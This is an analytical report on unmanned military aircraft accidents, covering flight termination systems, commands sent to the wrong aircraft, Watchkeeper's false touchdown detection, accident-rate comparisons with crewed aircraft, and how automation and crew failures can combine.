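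To be useful, a backup had to be fully independent of the system it backed up, including the part that acted on the aircraft. The board was willing to accept parachutes if the aircraft also had a separate system that could put it on a ballistic trajectory, making it fall instead of glide. This would probably destroy the aircraft, but it would limit how far it could travel.

#### Testing the whole chain

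Testing the radio, the electronics and the rocket separately would not have revealed the problem with the cable. The board asked for tests of the whole sequence, from the command to the parachute coming out, on equipment installed as it would be in flight. It also wanted crews to check before each flight that nothing blocked the parachute's path.

NASA had seen a related problem in July 1974 with the F-15 model, which a helicopter was supposed to catch in midair by its parachute. The design of the parachute release mechanism allowed it to be assembled incorrectly. The crew chief had done so, and an inspector had missed the mistake. The main parachute did not separate when the helicopter caught the model, and the helicopter's line broke. After the model landed, the wind dragged it for nearly a quarter of a mile.

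NASA and Aurora also divided responsibility for checking Perseus-B. NASA was responsible for range safety and Aurora for flight safety, and NASA kept its oversight to a minimum. The board wanted NASA's range safety office to approve the design and testing of every termination system on aircraft at the centre, including those that contractors maintained.

### Commands that reached the wrong aircraft

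The Shadow's engine-stop command caused a similar accident, although it was an ordinary control and not part of a flight termination system. A failure of the automatic landing system damaged one Shadow, and the crew sent a command to stop its engine. The damage had affected the aircraft's antenna, so the command did not get through. The station's software kept the command pending while waiting for an acknowledgement.

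The crew then had to take over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. As soon as they did, the station sent that aircraft the pending command, and it crashed too. Williams classed the accident as both a procedural error, because the crew had not finished the handover checklist, and a display problem, because the station did not clearly show the command's status.

Holding a command until the aircraft acknowledges it makes sense on an unreliable radio link, but the software wrongly applied the held command to whichever aircraft the station controlled at the time. If the software had attached the first Shadow's identity to the command, the second could have rejected it. The software could also have cancelled any pending commands when the station changed aircraft. Williams recommended a less automatic safeguard, making sure that a crew taking over knew what commands their station was about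 to send.

#### The signal from Nellis

On 29 March 1999 the Air Force lost a $45 million Global Hawk to a flight termination signal from another test range. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*, citing the Air Force, reported that the aircraft was at 41,000 feet over China Lake, California, when it picked up a test signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) confirms that the commands came from a range not involved in the flight and that nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

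The aircraft terminated its flight as designed. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, it shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps to make it spiral down. The pilot of an F-16 flying alongside saw it roll onto its back and dive. It crashed in a restricted area, and nobody was hurt.

The two-step sequence did not protect the Global Hawk because the aircraft received both the arm and destruct commands. Requiring two commands can prevent a single mistake or brief interference from destroying an aircraft, but the team at Nellis was deliberately testing a termination transmitter. FlightGlobal reported that the team was preparing for Global Hawk flights the following month, which would explain why the signal worked on this aircraft.

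Altitude made the mistake possible. These radio signals travel roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. For a transmitter at ground level and no mountains in the way, a common approximation is:

range in nautical miles = 1.23 × √(aircraft's altitude in feet)

The transmitter was about 140 nautical miles away. By this formula, an aircraft at 5,000 feet could receive a signal from up to 87 miles away, and one at 41,000 feet from up to about 249. Any aircraft above roughly 13,000 feet would have been within range of Nellis. But the Air Force required frequency coordination only within each training area, and Nellis and Edwards were in different ones.

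The manufacturer's earlier explanation, reported by Norris in Flight International, differed in some details. In that account, the signal came from a test of another remotely operated vehicle, and the Global Hawk had banked and briefly lost a protective signal that kept its termination system from firing. The Air Force later found that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating, which makes the loss of a protective signal doubtful unless that signal came from somewhere else. In both accounts, the command came from outside the flight.

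#### A command with an address

The Air Force changed its procedures after the crash, but a lasting solution also required different radios. The loss helped start work on a replacement termination system that used encrypted digital messages instead of tones. Encryption lets the receiver reject commands from anyone without the right key. The messages also need an address to identify which aircraft should respond, because two teams working with the same kind of aircraft might have the same key.

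The replacement took 11 years. NASA and the Air Force's test centre at Edwards accepted the first version for use in March 2010, and it first flew that July. They tested the command's whole path, from the range safety officer's panel through the transmitter to a receiver. They were also planning a version for up to five aircraft on one mission, which would make correct addressing essential.

Transferring control of the termination system was also risky, as another accident during development showed. In November 2001, about 55 seconds into a US missile's flight, a team tried to switch its termination receiver from a ground transmitter to one aboard an aircraft. The attempt set off the destruct system, according to NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001).

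US test ranges now have a common standard for these systems, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which covers monitoring, parachutes, testing of the complete system and single-point failures. Its terms for the newer receivers include a "command valid telemetry output", apparently the kind of confirmation the officer needed when Theseus failed to arm.

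### What does 0.999 at 95 percent confidence mean?

The Perseus-B board proposed that every flight termination system have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Such a system would fail, on average, no more than once in 1,000 uses. The confidence level describes how strong the evidence for that figure must be.

Suppose that engineers test a system many times without a failure. If its true reliability is exactly 0.999, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To reach 95 percent confidence, they need enough tests that a system no better than 0.999 would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

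0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A single failure would raise the required number of tests to about 4,740. Tow reported about 80 operations with the new encrypted system and no failures. Even if each had been a full test of termination, 80 successes would support a reliability of only about 0.963 at the same confidence, or one failure in 27 uses.

Firing thousands of parachutes from real aircraft would be too expensive. The FAA guide, which reports that the Air Force set the same figure as a goal for rockets, calls proof by testing alone impractical. Engineers instead combine some tests with calculations. They start with a failure, such as a parachute that does not open, and work back to its possible causes. They also consider what would happen if each part failed. US launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) therefore required a *predicted* reliability of 0.999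 at 95 percent confidence.

The prediction has to cover the whole system. If termination depends on five independent steps and each works 999 times in 1,000, all five will work only about 995 times in 1,000. The FAA also warns that calculations based on individual parts usually assume the parts do not interact, which makes the results too optimistic.

The throttle cable on Perseus-B caused that kind of interaction. The rocket fired properly, and the cable was not part of the termination system, so a calculation that covered only the system's parts could easily have missed the danger. Firing the parachute once on the ground with the cable in place would probably have revealed it.

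## Did more automation prevent these accidents?

Flight termination systems limit the harm once an aircraft is out of control. Designers also tried to prevent accidents by automating more of the flying. They had good reason to start with takeoff and landing, where external pilots made most of their mistakes.

### The Shadow's landing system

The Army's Shadow used a launcher for takeoff and the Tactical Automated Landing System (TALS) for landing, which usually needed no action from the pilot in the ground control station. This eliminated external pilot errors. Williams found human factors problems in 5 of 24 Shadow accidents, compared with 15 of 32 for the Hunter, which still used external pilots.

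But TALS failures played a part in six of the 24 Shadow accidents. External pilots' landing errors accounted for about the same share of Hunter accidents. The launcher seems to have solved the takeoff problem, but landing accidents remained common.

Part of the apparent drop in human error also comes from how the accidents were classified. A bad landing by an external pilot counts as a human factors accident. Williams gave TALS failures their own category, and his final comparison of the five aircraft types seems to add them to the mechanical and electrical failures. People designed, installed and maintained the landing system, but their mistakes would not show up as operator error.

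These figures do not show whether TALS made landing safer, because Williams had no count of landings. Six accidents would be a poor record over 600 landings but a very good one over 60,000. He also had too little detail to explain how the system failed.

Removing the external pilot also left nobody in a good position to stop TALS if it began to fly the Shadow into the ground. The crew could not see the landing, and the observer who reported the touchdown had no controls.

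### Correct logic, false data

Williams describes two accidents in which the automation worked as its designers intended but had the wrong information.

On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk had trouble regulating the temperature of its electronics compartment and landed at an alternate airport in its mission plan. The crew then commanded it to taxi, not knowing that a bug in the planning software had entered a taxi speed of 155 knots (about 178 miles per hour) at that point. The aircraft accelerated until it was going too fast for a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

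The usual schedule allowed ten days to validate a mission plan, but nobody caught the error, perhaps partly because the number belonged to an airport the aircraft was not expected to use. Williams thought the station should show the intended taxi speed when a crew gives the command to taxi. A software limit would have been more reliable, since no Global Hawk needs to taxi at 155 knots and a computer can reject that value without anyone reading it.

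Global Hawk crews also had trouble following what the aircraft was doing. Tvaryanas, the Air Force major who criticised the Predator's autopilot, found that they did not closely monitor the automated planning software, which made them less aware of the situation and less able to deal with faults. The displays gave them little help because status reports arrived in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation for computer data, and did not show how values changed over time.

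For example, if a compartment warmed from 40 to 50 degrees, a report in hexadecimal would show 28 and then 32. An operator would have to convert both numbers and remember the first to notice that the compartment was heating up. A simple graph would make the trend obvious.

The second accident involved the Fire Scout, a Navy unmanned helicopter based on a small crewed one. Ground handlers had damaged its antennas, and on 4 November 2000 its radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, read 2 feet while the helicopter was hovering at 500 feet. When the helicopter received the command to land, it descended 2 feet, to 498. The control system treated this as a landing and shut down the engine, as it was programmed to do.

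Shutting down after landing is sensible, but a single height reading is weak evidence that a helicopter has landed. A switch on the landing gear or a comparison with air pressure could have revealed the error. The gyro fault on Perseus-A made the aircraft swing for several minutes, which could have warned its operators, but the Fire Scout could hover normally until someone told it to land. Williams does not record whether the Fire Scout's operators could see the altimeter's reading, which would probably have been their only warning.

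### How did Watchkeeper detect a landing?

The British Army's Watchkeeper provides a later and much better documented test of automatic landing. The reconnaissance aircraft has an 11-metre wingspan and weighs up to 500 kilograms. Thales UK led its development, and the Army began flying it in 2014. By 2019 five of the 54 aircraft had crashed, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*.

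Watchkeeper's computer handles the whole flight, from starting the engine to stopping it. The crew cannot switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. The aviation forum thread *Another Watchkeeper down* quotes what appears to be an inquiry passage contrasting this with the Hermes 450, Watchkeeper's forerunner, which had a manual "sticks" mode. According to the passage, a pilot who can take over may be able to prevent a stall by holding the wings level at a safe power setting, even if the airspeed readings are wrong.

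The Hermes 450 also had a mechanical switch on its main wheels that detected contact with the ground. Thales replaced the switch with software on Watchkeeper because some of the switches had failed and the new aircraft had to use rough landing strips, where damage was more likely. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), a military investigation of one of the crashes, explains how the software worked:

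1. The aircraft passes the "connect point", where its landing approach begins, and turns on two laser altimeters.
2. When the lasers read less than 1 metre, the software starts looking for a touchdown.
3. It registers a touchdown if the aircraft's motion resembles a landing.
4. It checks for a bounce. Once the motion settles, it changes the aircraft's status to "on ground".
5. With that status set, the aircraft lowers its nose to press the front wheel onto the runway for steering.

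If the aircraft does not complete this sequence within 2.8 seconds of the low laser reading, the software abandons the landing and the aircraft climbs away for another attempt.

The third step relied on a simple calculation. When the main wheels hit the runway, they push the aircraft upwards while its nose begins to drop. The software therefore used:

touchdown value = vertical jolt − pitch rate

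The jolt is the vertical acceleration beyond normal gravity, in metres per second squared. A jolt above 7 for a tenth of a second counted as a touchdown. The pitch rate is in degrees per second and is negative when the nose is falling.

Suppose a real landing produces a jolt of 3 while the nose drops at 5 degrees per second. The value is 3 − (−5) = 8, which correctly registers as a touchdown. Now suppose the aircraft is high in the air and lowers its nose at 12 degrees per second. Everything aboard becomes lighter for a moment, so the jolt might be −3. The value is then −3 − (−12) = 9, which also registers as a touchdown.

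The laser reading was supposed to prevent this mistake by keeping the software from checking for a touchdown until the aircraft was just above the runway. But the lasers came on at the connect point, which was about 110 metres up on the day of the crash. The manufacturer listed their effective range as 50 metres, so they could not reliably measure the distance to the ground from there. They could still pick up a reflection from cloud just below the aircraft.

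Watchkeeper had other measurements of its height, from GPS and air pressure, but the software did not compare them with the laser readings at the connect point. The landing software also did not use the mechanical switch on the nose wheel, which kept the radar and a high-powered laser from operating on the ground.

### Three approaches in fog

On 2 November 2015, aircraft WK006 returned to Boscombe Down airfield in southern England in fog and cloud below 100 feet. The ground radar that normally guided landings was not working, so the aircraft used GPS. The crew followed a published low-cloud procedure and selected an override to stop false ground-proximity warnings from ending the approach.

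All three approaches began with the lasers mistaking cloud for the ground, more than 300 feet up:

| Approach | Laser readings | Touchdown registered? | After 2.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 and 0.85 m | No | Aircraft climbed away |
| Second | 0.25 and 0.78 m | Yes, with a bounce | Aircraft climbed away |
| Third | 0.34 and 0.94 m | Yes, with a bounce | Crew's override blocked the climb |

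The crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" each time. It meant that a landing sequence had started but not finished in time, but it did not show that the sequence had started hundreds of feet too high. On the second and third approaches, the screen also showed "Air Jump", the software's term for a bounce. An aircraft cannot bounce at 300 feet, so a crew who knew the term could have worked out that the software had registered a false touchdown. However, the message appeared only briefly, and the manuals did not explain the logic behind it.

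After the second failure the crew selected "master override", which blocked every automatic reason for abandoning a landing. This had a hidden effect, because abandoning an approach also reset the aircraft's status to "in air". That reset had cleared the false touchdown on the second approach without harm. With the override on, the software kept the false touchdown, waited for the bounce to end, and changed the status to "on ground" at 325 feet.

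The aircraft then flew a normal approach for almost a minute. At 23 feet, when the aircraft should have begun to level out, the software skipped to the step for an aircraft already on the ground and pushed the nose down. WK006 hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

The crew could have saved the aircraft at any point in that minute by aborting manually, which master override did not block. A manual abort would have reset the status just as an automatic abort did. But the approach looked normal, and they had selected the override because they wanted the aircraft to land.

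The inquiry panel thought the operators had turned off the protections too soon. The aircraft had taken off less than five hours earlier with about 14 hours' fuel, so they could have waited for better weather or asked for advice. I find this criticism fair but incomplete. After two unexplained failures, the operators had reason to find out what was wrong before turning off the protections. However, the documents called Watchkeeper an all-weather aircraft and set no cloud or visibility limits for landing. Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own flights at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the Army's operators or the ministry's airworthiness authority.

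The controls were also confusing. The labels on the low-cloud override and another override were swapped, a known problem that crews had to work around.

### Why had an earlier crash not prevented this one?

Watchkeeper's software had already registered a false touchdown on another aircraft, WK031, at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. The crew worried that reflections from a wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters. FlightGlobal reported that they selected an override for the altimeters and then master override. If the software rejected the altimeters' readings while master override was on, it began checking for touchdown at a height of 20 metres instead of 1 metre. A gust then moved the aircraft in a way that met the software's test for touchdown, and the software lowered the nose while the aircraft was still in the air.

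The WK031 investigators issued safety advice about the software, and the Military Aviation Authority circulated it in February 2015. The Ministry of Defence's project team decided that the flaw limited what Watchkeeper could do but was not a safety problem. It reasoned that the aircraft would probably crash on the runway, away from people, and that the same weather was unlikely to recur. The weather was different on the day of the second crash, but fog and an ordinary manoeuvre produced the same false touchdown.

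Thales had suggested several design changes, including a physical switch on the wheels. Work on them stalled while the project team waited for the WK031 inquiry to report and Thales waited for instructions. The ministry published the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) on 12 August 2016, nine months after WK006 crashed.

The second inquiry recommended changing the software and reviewing every way it could register a touchdown while the aircraft was still flying. The Defence Safety Authority's director general wrote that, despite help from industry, the panel had never understood the control system well enough to say whether other conditions might trigger the fault. If specialists with months to study the recorded data could not predict the software's behaviour, a crew had little chance of doing so during an approach.

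Two more Watchkeepers crashed in February and March 2017. Janes reported problems with the flight-control system and operating in cold weather. Richard Felton, by then the former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also said they had given its crews too much complexity to deal with.

### The landing that the computer missed

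The opposite error occurred on 13 June 2018, when WK050 landed at West Wales Airport beyond its planned touchdown point and the computer failed to register that it was on the ground. As the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the software abandoned the landing and opened the throttle, and the aircraft began to climb. The pilot cut the engine when the aircraft was 12 metres up. It glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, about 900 metres beyond where it should have landed.

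WK050's automation made an error, but its fallback was working. According to the official report, as quoted from The Register in the forum thread *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*, the aircraft would have completed its climb if the pilot had left it alone, and the crew could then have commanded another approach.

Strictly speaking, this was not a joint failure, because the automation was dealing with the problem when the pilot intervened. But the pilot's decision is understandable, since an aircraft that has just landed and then speeds up towards a road looks out of control. Stopping the engine might have been reasonable on the runway, but the pilot did it a few seconds later, when the aircraft was in the air and the command guaranteed a crash.

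The pilot also had few choices. A pilot with a stick could have continued the climb by hand or tried to land ahead. Watchkeeper's ground control station had dedicated keys for abandoning a landing and for cutting the engine, and the aircraft was already abandoning the landing. A clear message that the climb was part of this maneuver might have stopped the pilot from cutting the engine.

It is unclear what the pilot's screen showed. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report under a freedom of information request but removed some technical details to protect a contractor's commercial interests. Forces News and The Register describe what the aircraft and pilot did, but not which messages the pilot saw. "Pilot error" is accurate but may be incomplete, because the station may have given the pilot a good reason to wait.

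WK006 and WK050 also illustrate a design problem that better training cannot solve. If the test for a touchdown is too loose, the software can register a manoeuvre in the air as a landing, but making the test stricter may cause it to miss a gentle landing. Adding an independent measurement, such as a wheel switch, can reduce both errors, though designers still have to decide what the aircraft should do when the switch and the software disagree.

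### What happened to the errors?

Automation removed some errors completely. A Shadow or Watchkeeper operator cannot confuse left and right when the aircraft is flying toward them, because nobody steers it by hand.

Other errors moved to people who worked long before the flight. The Global Hawk's 155-knot taxi speed came from planning software, and Watchkeeper's false touchdowns came from engineers' assumptions about how a landing differs from ordinary flight. These errors can be harder to catch, because the person who made them is not watching when they take effect. They can also affect every aircraft that uses the same software, whereas an external pilot who misjudges a landing damages only one. The flaw that destroyed WK031 was still there for WK006 a year later. But engineers can correct a software flaw across a whole fleet, which is much easier than making every pilot land well every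 time. The organisations responsible for Watchkeeper did not make that correction after the first crash.

Automation also created decisions that external pilots never had to make. The crew of WK006 had to decide whether to block a protection without knowing why it had activated. They wrongly blocked it, trusting the automation to land the aircraft after it had twice aborted the landing. The pilot of WK050 had seconds to judge whether an unexpected climb was a fault or a recovery, and mistakenly stopped the automation during a correct recovery.

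The MQ-9 may offer a compromise between manual and automatic landing. In 2004, when Williams wrote, pilots landed both Predator models by hand. The Air Force has since added automatic takeoff and landing to the MQ-9, but its pilots still have a stick. Unlike Watchkeeper's crews, they can take over by hand from a failing automatic landing if they notice the failure in time and have kept up their manual landing skills.

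Automatic landing may benefit the Predator less than it did aircraft with external pilots. Williams attributed only one of the eight Predator accidents involving human factors to a landing error, and six to mistakes in procedure. Automatic landing would not prevent an accident caused by a crew skipping a checklist while changing control stations. A fair test would compare accidents per landing with the automatic system on and off, and would count accidents against the system if the crew mistakenly overrode it or took over needlessly. That comparison cannot be made from the Air Force's accident reports, because each examines a single crash.

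## How often did operator and automation problems contribute to accidents?

Several researchers sorted the US military's accident records by cause to estimate how common each kind of accident was, which an investigation of a single crash cannot show. Their results differ widely. For the Predator alone, estimates of the share of accidents due to human error range from 16 to 80 percent, depending on the years and the method.

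### How often did unmanned aircraft crash?

By September 2003, the Pioneer had had 334 mishaps (the US military's word for accidents) per 100,000 flight hours, the Hunter 55 and the Predator 32. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable calculated these rates in a 2005 study for the Air Force. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) quotes these rates and gives the Air Force's overall rate for Class A mishaps as slightly under two. Class A, the most severe category, then meant a death or more than $1 million of damage.

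The rates depend heavily on which accidents count. The Pioneer had flown about 20,000 hours, so a rate of 334 per 100,000 hours implies about 67 mishaps. But the Navy's safety centre gave Williams a list of 239 Pioneer mishaps between 1986 and 2002, which would make the rate nearly 1,200. The lower figure presumably leaves out minor damage. A threshold based on cost can also leave out lost aircraft. A Shadow costs $325,000, which is below the Class A limit, according to *Human Factors in U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (2006).

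New aircraft types crash more often than established ones, which also complicates comparisons with crewed aircraft. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, put Predator losses over five years at 14.2 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.6 for the A-10, a crewed attack aircraft. By the end of that period, Air Force Predators had flown about 141,000 hours in total and A-10s more than 4 million.

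Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, made a fairer comparison. They took the MQ-9 and six crewed Air Force types and calculated each one's Class A rate from its first flights up to the same number of hours:

| Aircraft | First 100,000 hours | First 506,000 hours | First 1.14 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
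| F-16 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| F-15 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| A-10 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| U-2 | 13.3 | 6.1 | not reached |
| B-1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | not reached |
| F-22 | 6.4 | not reached | not reached |

Only the F-16's record differed significantly from the MQ-9's, and the F-16's was worse. Nullmeyer and colleagues had already noticed that the original Predator's early rates looked much like those of the early F-16.

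The finding of "no significant difference" is limited evidence that the MQ-9 and F-22 had similar accident rates. Over the first 100,000 hours, the MQ-9's rate was nearly twice the F-22's, but the test compared them at only three points. It also treated each point as a separate random sample, although each rate includes all the earlier accidents. Jaussi and Hoffmann acknowledged that this was an unusual use of the test and meant it as a description rather than a proof.

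The MQ-9 also had some advantages over the F-16, F-15 and A-10. Those aircraft all reached a million hours in the mid-1980s, and the Air Force's overall accident rate has fallen since then. The MQ-9's makers and crews could learn from years of Predator crashes. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the early rates were high simply because nobody was on board, though it does not show that crewed and unmanned aircraft crashed for the same reasons.

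### What did the accident records blame?

Williams first classified each accident as involving human factors, maintenance, the failure of an aircraft part, or more than one of these. He then divided the human factors cases by type, such as display problems or mistakes in procedure.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) |
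| Shadow | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%), plus 6 landing-system failures |
| Pioneer | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) |
| Predator | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |

Equipment failure was the larger cause for every type except the Predator, although the Hunter's figures are almost equal. The main reason was probably cost-cutting. A 2003 Pentagon reliability study, which Williams cites, found that designers cared more about saving money on unmanned aircraft than on crewed ones. Dyke Weatherington, an official in the defence secretary's office, told Norris that "we have cut corners and that has reduced reliability". Some unmanned aircraft had wooden propellers and poor seals against rain. Small aircraft were also vulnerable to ice, as a tenth of an inch on a Pioneer's wings was equivalent to an inch on a Boeing 747's.

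Many of the human factors cases were landing errors by external pilots, which had little to do with automation. These errors made up 47 percent of the Hunter's human factors cases and 68 percent of the Pioneer's (46 of 68). Without them, human factors would account for only 22 of the 239 Pioneer accidents, or about 9 percent.

Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, examined 56 Army accidents between 1995 and 2003. They found human error in 18 (32 percent) and equipment failure in 25 (45 percent). Human error was the only cause in six accidents and occurred alongside equipment failure in seven.

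The Army had not determined a cause for another 17 of the 56 accidents. Excluding them raises the share involving human error from 32 to 46 percent. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the unexplained accidents involved human error.

Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable reviewed 221 mishaps across all the services from 1994 to 2003 that each caused at least $20,000 of damage. They found human factors in 133, or 60.2 percent. According to Adams (2005), an aviation journalist who interviewed Tvaryanas, the study also found that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators with no military flight training. This is some evidence against blaming the crashes on the Army's and Navy's use of non-pilot operators.

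### Did Predator crews get worse?

Nullmeyer and colleagues studied all 30 Class A mishaps involving Air Force Predators from fiscal years 1997 to 2006. The dominant cause shifted from equipment failure in the first half to operator error in the second. They calculated that a shift this large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

The authors give the number of mishaps and the overall rate for each period. Multiplying the overall rate by each cause's share gives the last two rows of this table:

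| | 1997–2003 | 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps | 15 | 15 |
| Blamed on operators | 6 | 12 |
| Blamed on equipment or maintenance | 9 | 3 |
| All mishaps per 100,000 hours | 23 | under 11 |
| Operator mishaps per 100,000 hours | about 9 | under 9 |
| Equipment or maintenance mishaps per 100,000 hours | about 14 | about 2 |

Operators' share of the mishaps doubled from 40 to 80 percent, mainly because equipment failures became rare. Operators still crashed about as often per flight hour, but the number of operator mishaps rose because the Air Force increased its flying from under 3,000 hours in 1997 to almost 60,000 in 2006.

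Two opposite trends could still have produced a steady rate. Nullmeyer and colleagues thought that newer crews had less experience, which should have made errors more common, and investigators increasingly cited gaps in skill, knowledge and teamwork. Better equipment may have offset some of this, but investigators still named the ground control station's displays and controls as a cause or major factor in almost half of the later mishaps.

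### Why do the percentages disagree?

The studies did not all count the same thing. The 2003 Pentagon study attributed 16 percent of Predator system failures to human error, while Williams found human factors in 67 percent of Predator accidents. Not every system failure causes an accident, and an accident can have several causes.

Suppose ten aircraft crash after an engine fault, and in six cases the crew could have landed safely but made a mistake. A study that records every contributing cause would find human error in 60 percent of the crashes, while one that records only what went wrong first would find none. Both results would be correct, but only recording every cause would reveal that better crew responses might have saved six aircraft.

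Researchers also differ over how important a factor must be before they count it. Williams reports that an earlier review by Tvaryanas found that 89 percent of Predator accident reports discussed problems with the controls and displays. Investigators called those problems a cause in 44 percent of these cases, or about 39 percent of all the accidents. Either 89 or 39 percent could be a fair summary, depending on whether the reader wants to know how often the problems were present or how often investigators considered them a cause.

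FlightGlobal wrote that mechanical problems caused 12 of the first 15 Predator mishaps in the 2007 study. The study itself blamed equipment or maintenance for nine and operators for the other six. Four of those six also involved a badly designed interface, so the study counted equipment as a cause of some kind in 13.

Some classification systems made design problems hard to find. Manning and colleagues used a version of HFACS, the system that the MIT group later applied to the Nogales crash. Their version placed poor equipment design under organisational resource management, and they assigned no accidents to that category. Williams searched a later and larger set of accidents in the same Army database and found display problems in one Hunter accident and two Shadow accidents.

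The original reports often contained too little information for detailed classification. The Army investigated these crashes as ground accidents, using a form with a yes-or-no question about whether "the individual" had made a mistake. Eleven of the 56 reports listed the operator as having had no sleep in the previous 24 hours, which Manning and colleagues rejected as implausible. They also warned that other researchers might classify the same accidents differently.

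The Navy's records were even less detailed, with only a brief description of each mishap. Williams's figures for the Pioneer add up to 239, the number of accidents, so each accident must have been assigned only one cause, though some surely had more. The Air Force investigated its Class A mishaps much more thoroughly, which gave it more chances to find a human contribution. This may explain part of the gap between the Pioneer's 28 percent and the Predator's 67 percent.

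The Predator figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 accidents. Reclassifying one accident would change it by about 8 percentage points. If the 12 were a random sample from a much larger number of Predator accidents, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 35 to 90 percent.

Jaussi and Hoffmann cite a larger 2013 study by Giese, Carr and Chahl, which found human error in only 42 percent of 52 Class A mishaps involving the two Predator models between 2004 and 2012. Nullmeyer and colleagues had blamed operators for 80 percent of the Predator mishaps from 2004 to 2006. Human error may have become less common after 2006, or the two teams may have defined it differently.

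### Can these records give a joint-failure rate?

Williams assigned 15 causes to the 12 Predator accidents: eight to human factors, five to aircraft failures and two to maintenance. At least one accident (8 percent) involved both human factors and an aircraft failure, because those two categories total 13. At most three (25 percent) could have involved both, because there are only three more causes than accidents.

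That range is not an estimate of joint failures. In Williams's system, an "aircraft failure" is a broken mechanical or electrical part, which may have nothing to do with the autopilot. If an autopilot worked as designed but dived near the ground to maintain airspeed, that would not count as an aircraft failure. Williams also did not identify which accidents combined an interface fault with an automation fault.

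Nullmeyer and colleagues come closer to counting accidents that involved both problems. In seven of the 30 mishaps they studied (23 percent), the Air Force blamed the operators but also named the equipment as a cause. "Equipment" includes displays and controls, so a confusing keyboard would count even if no automation was involved. The figure also leaves out accidents blamed on a broken part that the crew had no way to detect. The Perseus-A accident would probably fall into that group, because it started with a worn gyro.

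Choosing from about 360 detailed factors, the Air Force Safety Center's analysts named automation as a cause of two of the 30 mishaps and a lesser factor in two more. They named "channelized attention", which means concentrating on one thing and missing others, as a cause of four and a lesser factor in five. The published table gives only a total for each factor, so readers cannot tell whether any accident involved both.

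Tvaryanas and Thompson looked directly for causes that occurred together. They collected 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents, including 41 near misses, and found that crew members had contributed to 48. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding factors that tend to appear in the same cases, and found four recurring patterns. Each linked one type of crew error to underlying problems such as poor equipment or management.

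Two of the patterns were consistent with crews failing to perceive what was happening around the aircraft, which is the first level of situation awareness. These patterns accounted for 57 percent of the 48 crew-related cases, or about 27 of the 95. Tvaryanas and Thompson traced most of the crew-related cases to organisational problems and the "technological environment", which includes displays, controls and automation.

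This is the best statistical evidence that poor awareness and poor design went together, but the researchers were exploring the data rather than testing a prediction. An investigator who believes that bad displays cause inattention may also be more likely to record both. The category combines automation with ordinary equipment, so 57 percent is not a joint-failure rate either.

A researcher calculating how often operator and automation problems contributed to accidents would need to know what the automation did in each accident, what the crew could see, and whether they had time to respond. When Williams asked the services for their records, the Air Force would not release its detailed reports to the public, and the Army and Navy had written hardly any.

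## Why does automation make its own failures harder to catch?

Accident records do not give a rate for joint failures of automation and crews, but a simple calculation shows why it could be much higher than their separate failure rates suggest.

### Two safeguards that may not multiply

Suppose that, in an invented fleet, a fault occurs in 1 percent of flights. The automation misses 10 percent of faults and the crew also misses 10 percent. The fleet loses an aircraft only when both miss the same fault:

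loss rate = fault rate × automation's miss rate × crew's miss rate on the faults the automation missed

If the two kinds of miss are independent, the crew misses 10 percent of the faults that the automation misses, the same share as for any other faults. The loss rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 flight in 10,000. But if the crew misses 80 percent of those faults, the rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0008, or 8 flights in 10,000.

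The crew's average score can be the same in both cases. In 100,000 flights there would be 1,000 faults:

| | Faults | Crew misses, if independent | Crew misses, if dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation deals with the fault | 900 | 90 | 20 |
| Automation misses the fault | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| All faults | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The dependent crew misses only about 2.2 percent of the faults that the automation handles (20 of 900), so its overall miss rate is 10 percent. Those 20 misses are harmless, but each of the other 80 leads to the loss of an aircraft. Both crews would get the same score on a test of randomly chosen faults. A test of ten faults that the automation misses would probably reveal the difference, since one crew would miss about one and the other about eight.

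When their failures are dependent, automation and crew together are also barely better than either alone. Either automation alone or an unaided crew that missed 10 percent of faults would lose 10 aircraft in 10,000 flights, while the two together would lose 8.

Better automation does not always reduce losses. In the independent case, halving the automation's miss rate to 5 percent would halve the losses if the crew stayed as alert and skilled as before. If the crew's miss rate on the remaining faults doubled to 20 percent, losses would return to 1 in 10,000 flights. If it rose by less than that, the fleet would still be safer than before, so some decline in the crew's performance is not by itself an argument against the automation.

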